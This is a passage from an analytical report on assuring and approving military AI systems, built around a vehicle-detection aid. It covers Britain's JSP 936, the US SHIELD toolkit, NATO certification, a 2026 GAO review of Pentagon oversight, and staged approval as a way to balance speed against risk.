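Strength in one ground for trust can sometimes make up for weakness in another, if both protect against the same harm. In the earlier example of the aid in snow, 100 objects produce 24 wrong marks, compared with four on a clear day. If trained analysts reject five in six of the wrong marks, four remain, so the analysts' knowledge has made up for the aid's extra false alarms.

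Having analysts check the objects that the aid marks has not helped with the eight vehicles it misses in snow. To find those, the analysts would have to search the unmarked objects as well, which may take nearly as long as working without the aid. An official who hears that "a human checks the output" should therefore ask which errors the human can see.

The two safeguards may also fail together. Suppose the aid makes 100 wrong marks a month. The analyst catches 75 of them, and a second reviewer would normally catch 60 per cent of wrong marks. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer misses 10 of the remaining 25. But both look at the same blurred images, and the 25 the analyst missed are probably the hardest to catch. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of those, 20 get through.

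Strong performance can partly make up for weak governability, as it does for artillery shells, but a learned model would need evidence of strong performance across very varied conditions. Strong governability is less likely to make up for poor performance. A reliable off switch limits the harm a poor system can do, but an aid that analysts keep having to switch off is of little use.

Strength on one ground for trust cannot always make up for weakness on another. An unlawful attack is still unlawful if the model finds 99 per cent of its targets, and a careful legal review will not reveal a camera setting that halves detection without warning. Each ground should therefore have a minimum, with trade-offs allowed only above it. The minimums depend on the use, and can be lower for an aid that suggests where to look than for a drone that dives at a target.

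### Britain's procedure

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, contains the most detailed public procedure. It explicitly covers software that detects objects in surveillance imagery, so it would apply to the vehicle aid.

A project team begins with an ethical risk assessment, which it repeats whenever a material change alters the project's risks. The team rates each risk by its combined impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who must approve the project. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the investment committee. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Uses of AI in weapons, and novel or contentious uses, receive special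 attention.

The rating is for residual risk, the risk left if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is reasonable in principle, since the system is meant to be used with its safeguards. But it lets a team lower its rating, and so avoid senior scrutiny, by listing safeguards that nobody has tested. For example, a team may list an operator who is supposed to catch the aid's mistakes. Approvers should count her as a safeguard only if drills show that she does catch them.

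JSP 936 calls for evidence on all four grounds. Developers must show that the system works across its approved conditions and behaves safely outside them. Anyone who supplies a model must pass on its known errors and weaknesses. Training should include unusual cases that force people back to older ways of working. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must take it out of use until the right level of management has reviewed it.

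Each major organisation in the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who checks that projects have proper assurance. When a system moves from development to operational use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board also sends the second permanent under secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance with evidence that auditors can check. The statement helps show that someone is in charge, but it can't replace the monitoring a squadron needs to learn promptly that it should stop using the aid.

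The directive permits trade-offs between ethical risks and military effectiveness, provided that the senior officer identifies and manages them. It doesn't specify how much ethical risk a given gain in effectiveness justifies. It also lets teams argue that AI is no riskier than the people or software it replaces. If analysts alone find 600 of 1,000 vehicles, there is a good case for an aid that helps them find 650, even though it is far from perfect. But the approver should check which vehicles are among the 650, because the total could rise while the squadron misses more rocket launchers. The directive forbids the ministry to adopt a system that is too hard to assure.

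It is harder to tell how much of this happens in practice. In its cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished in November 2024. The second part, which contains an ethical risk assessment toolkit, was not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from the team behind a British set of training cards. Outsiders therefore cannot check how teams arrive at their ratings.

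The Ministry of Defence has since made some progress. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) says that every major organisation in the ministry has appointed its senior officer, according to a summary in UK Defence Journal. The Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon says indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design their systems and provide evidence about them. In 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined practical difficulties in applying the directive, according to PulseAugur. These sources describe appointments and guidance, which are easier to count than cases where a bad system was stopped.

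### The US toolkit and NATO's certificate

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer released a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. Its central assessment, called SHIELD, takes a project team through six activities. The team identifies the relevant principles and its concerns about the system, turns those concerns into requirements and measures, uses tools to reduce the problems, evaluates those that remain, records its decisions, and monitors the system in service.

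For the vehicle aid, a team might record the concern that snow hides vehicles, set a minimum detection rate in snow, collect more winter images, retest, and watch for snow after fielding. These steps would produce much of the material for an assurance case, but someone would still have to write the argument and decide whether it was good enough. It is unclear how actively the Pentagon still maintains the toolkit.

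NATO has been working on a certificate that members could share. In November 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence, the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI and advice on managing risk. No finished standard appears to be public as of December 2026.

A shared certificate could save allies from repeating many of the same checks. Under JSP 936, a British senior officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it, and every ally with a similar rule would have to make a similar check. But the certificate would need to state the conditions it covers, because one based on tests over Sicilian farmland in July would be little help to a Norwegian unit in January.

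### What GAO found in October 2026

On 14 October 2026, GAO published its review of responsible AI at the Pentagon, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, each about one selected project, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Most had taken at least first steps to apply the six responsible AI tenets of 2021.

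KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states the first result more strongly, reporting that no requirements matched the tenets in these four cases.

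The answers about monitoring are more worrying than those about requirements. A project can follow the tenets without mentioning them in its requirements, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. But specifying events that withdraw approval is useless if nobody is looking for them. The monthly check on the vehicle aid, for example, needs one person to search the sample and another to act on the result. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since a team that finds no risks has often not looked very hard.

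Ten selected projects cannot show how common these problems are across the department. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7 to 65 per cent.

In February, the Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help such teams, had filled only three of its ten posts. It had one person for every 126 reported uses, although the services do most of the work themselves. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised, according to Military Times. Four of the ten components also said that, while the division's working council was not meeting, they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

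GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but eight days is little time to hire staff.

### Counting delay as a risk

Hegseth's guidance on counter-drone weapons addresses the risk of withholding approval. He issued it in late September 2026 and followed it with a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones.

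The correction mainly removed references to a deputy general counsel for the programmes involved, including a line about that lawyer's help in coordinating fielding reviews. Legal reviews still take place, but completed reviews now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force, an organisation whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use.

Recording the risk of delay is a good idea. Drones have repeatedly flown over US bases, and an official who refuses a request should have to consider what happens if the next drone carries explosives. An assurance case describes the risk of using a system but not the risk of going without it, and it ought to include both.

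A record of delays alone would be one-sided. Suppose a base without a counter-drone system can expect one serious drone attack every ten years, and a new system would stop four in five of them, or 0.08 attacks a year. If the system also brought down a friendly aircraft once in 50 years, or 0.02 a year, the base should probably install it. If it did so once in five years, the base should not, at least if the two events are about equally bad. An official who has to report refusals but not mistaken approvals will tend to approve the system in both cases. She should have to record both risks, with the evidence for each.

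### Paperwork and speed

Critics of assurance can cite the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, which closely resembles an assurance case, had missed the danger. The people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for some 30 years, and they treated the work largely as paperwork.

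An AI programme could easily repeat this. A team that already believes in the vehicle aid will look for evidence that supports the top claim, and a long document can make a weak argument harder to spot. The best protection is probably to pay someone outside the team to look for faults in the argument, and to keep the case short enough for the approving official to read. She should also be able to name something that would have made her refuse approval.

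"Responsible AI is not free", as the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) put it, and budgets for assurance need to cover training, skills and technical checks. Managers of a small programme may reasonably ask whether to spend the money on a better model instead. JSP 936 partly addresses this concern by calling for effort in proportion to the risk and excluding ordinary office tools whose output carries little risk.

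The complaint about speed is weaker when officials can approve a system in stages. In an earlier example, analysts found 200 more vehicles a year with the aid than without it. If testers need six months to collect enough snowy images, analysts would miss about 100 vehicles if officials withheld the aid until then. If officials released it immediately for snow-free days while testers collected the images, analysts would miss only about ten, assuming that it snows one day in ten and sightings are spread evenly.

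GAO's 2025 review of weapons testing found that starting early also helps. The Navy rejected one of its recommendations, to formalise continuing user feedback in test plans. The Navy replied that its policy already required programmes to work with the fleet, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. A conditional release makes this feedback more important, since the first users will often be the first to see conditions that the testers left out.

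Conditional release can fail if units under pressure use the aid in snow anyway, or if busy officials renew a temporary approval without reading the new evidence. Engineers can reduce both problems by having the software hide its marks when it detects snow and stop working on the expiry date unless someone renews the approval, although a unit in combat would need a way to override the date. Staged approval also requires at least one set of conditions in which the evidence is already good, such as a clear day over farmland for the vehicle aid. Testers may not yet be able to name such conditions for an agent that chooses its own sources and tools.
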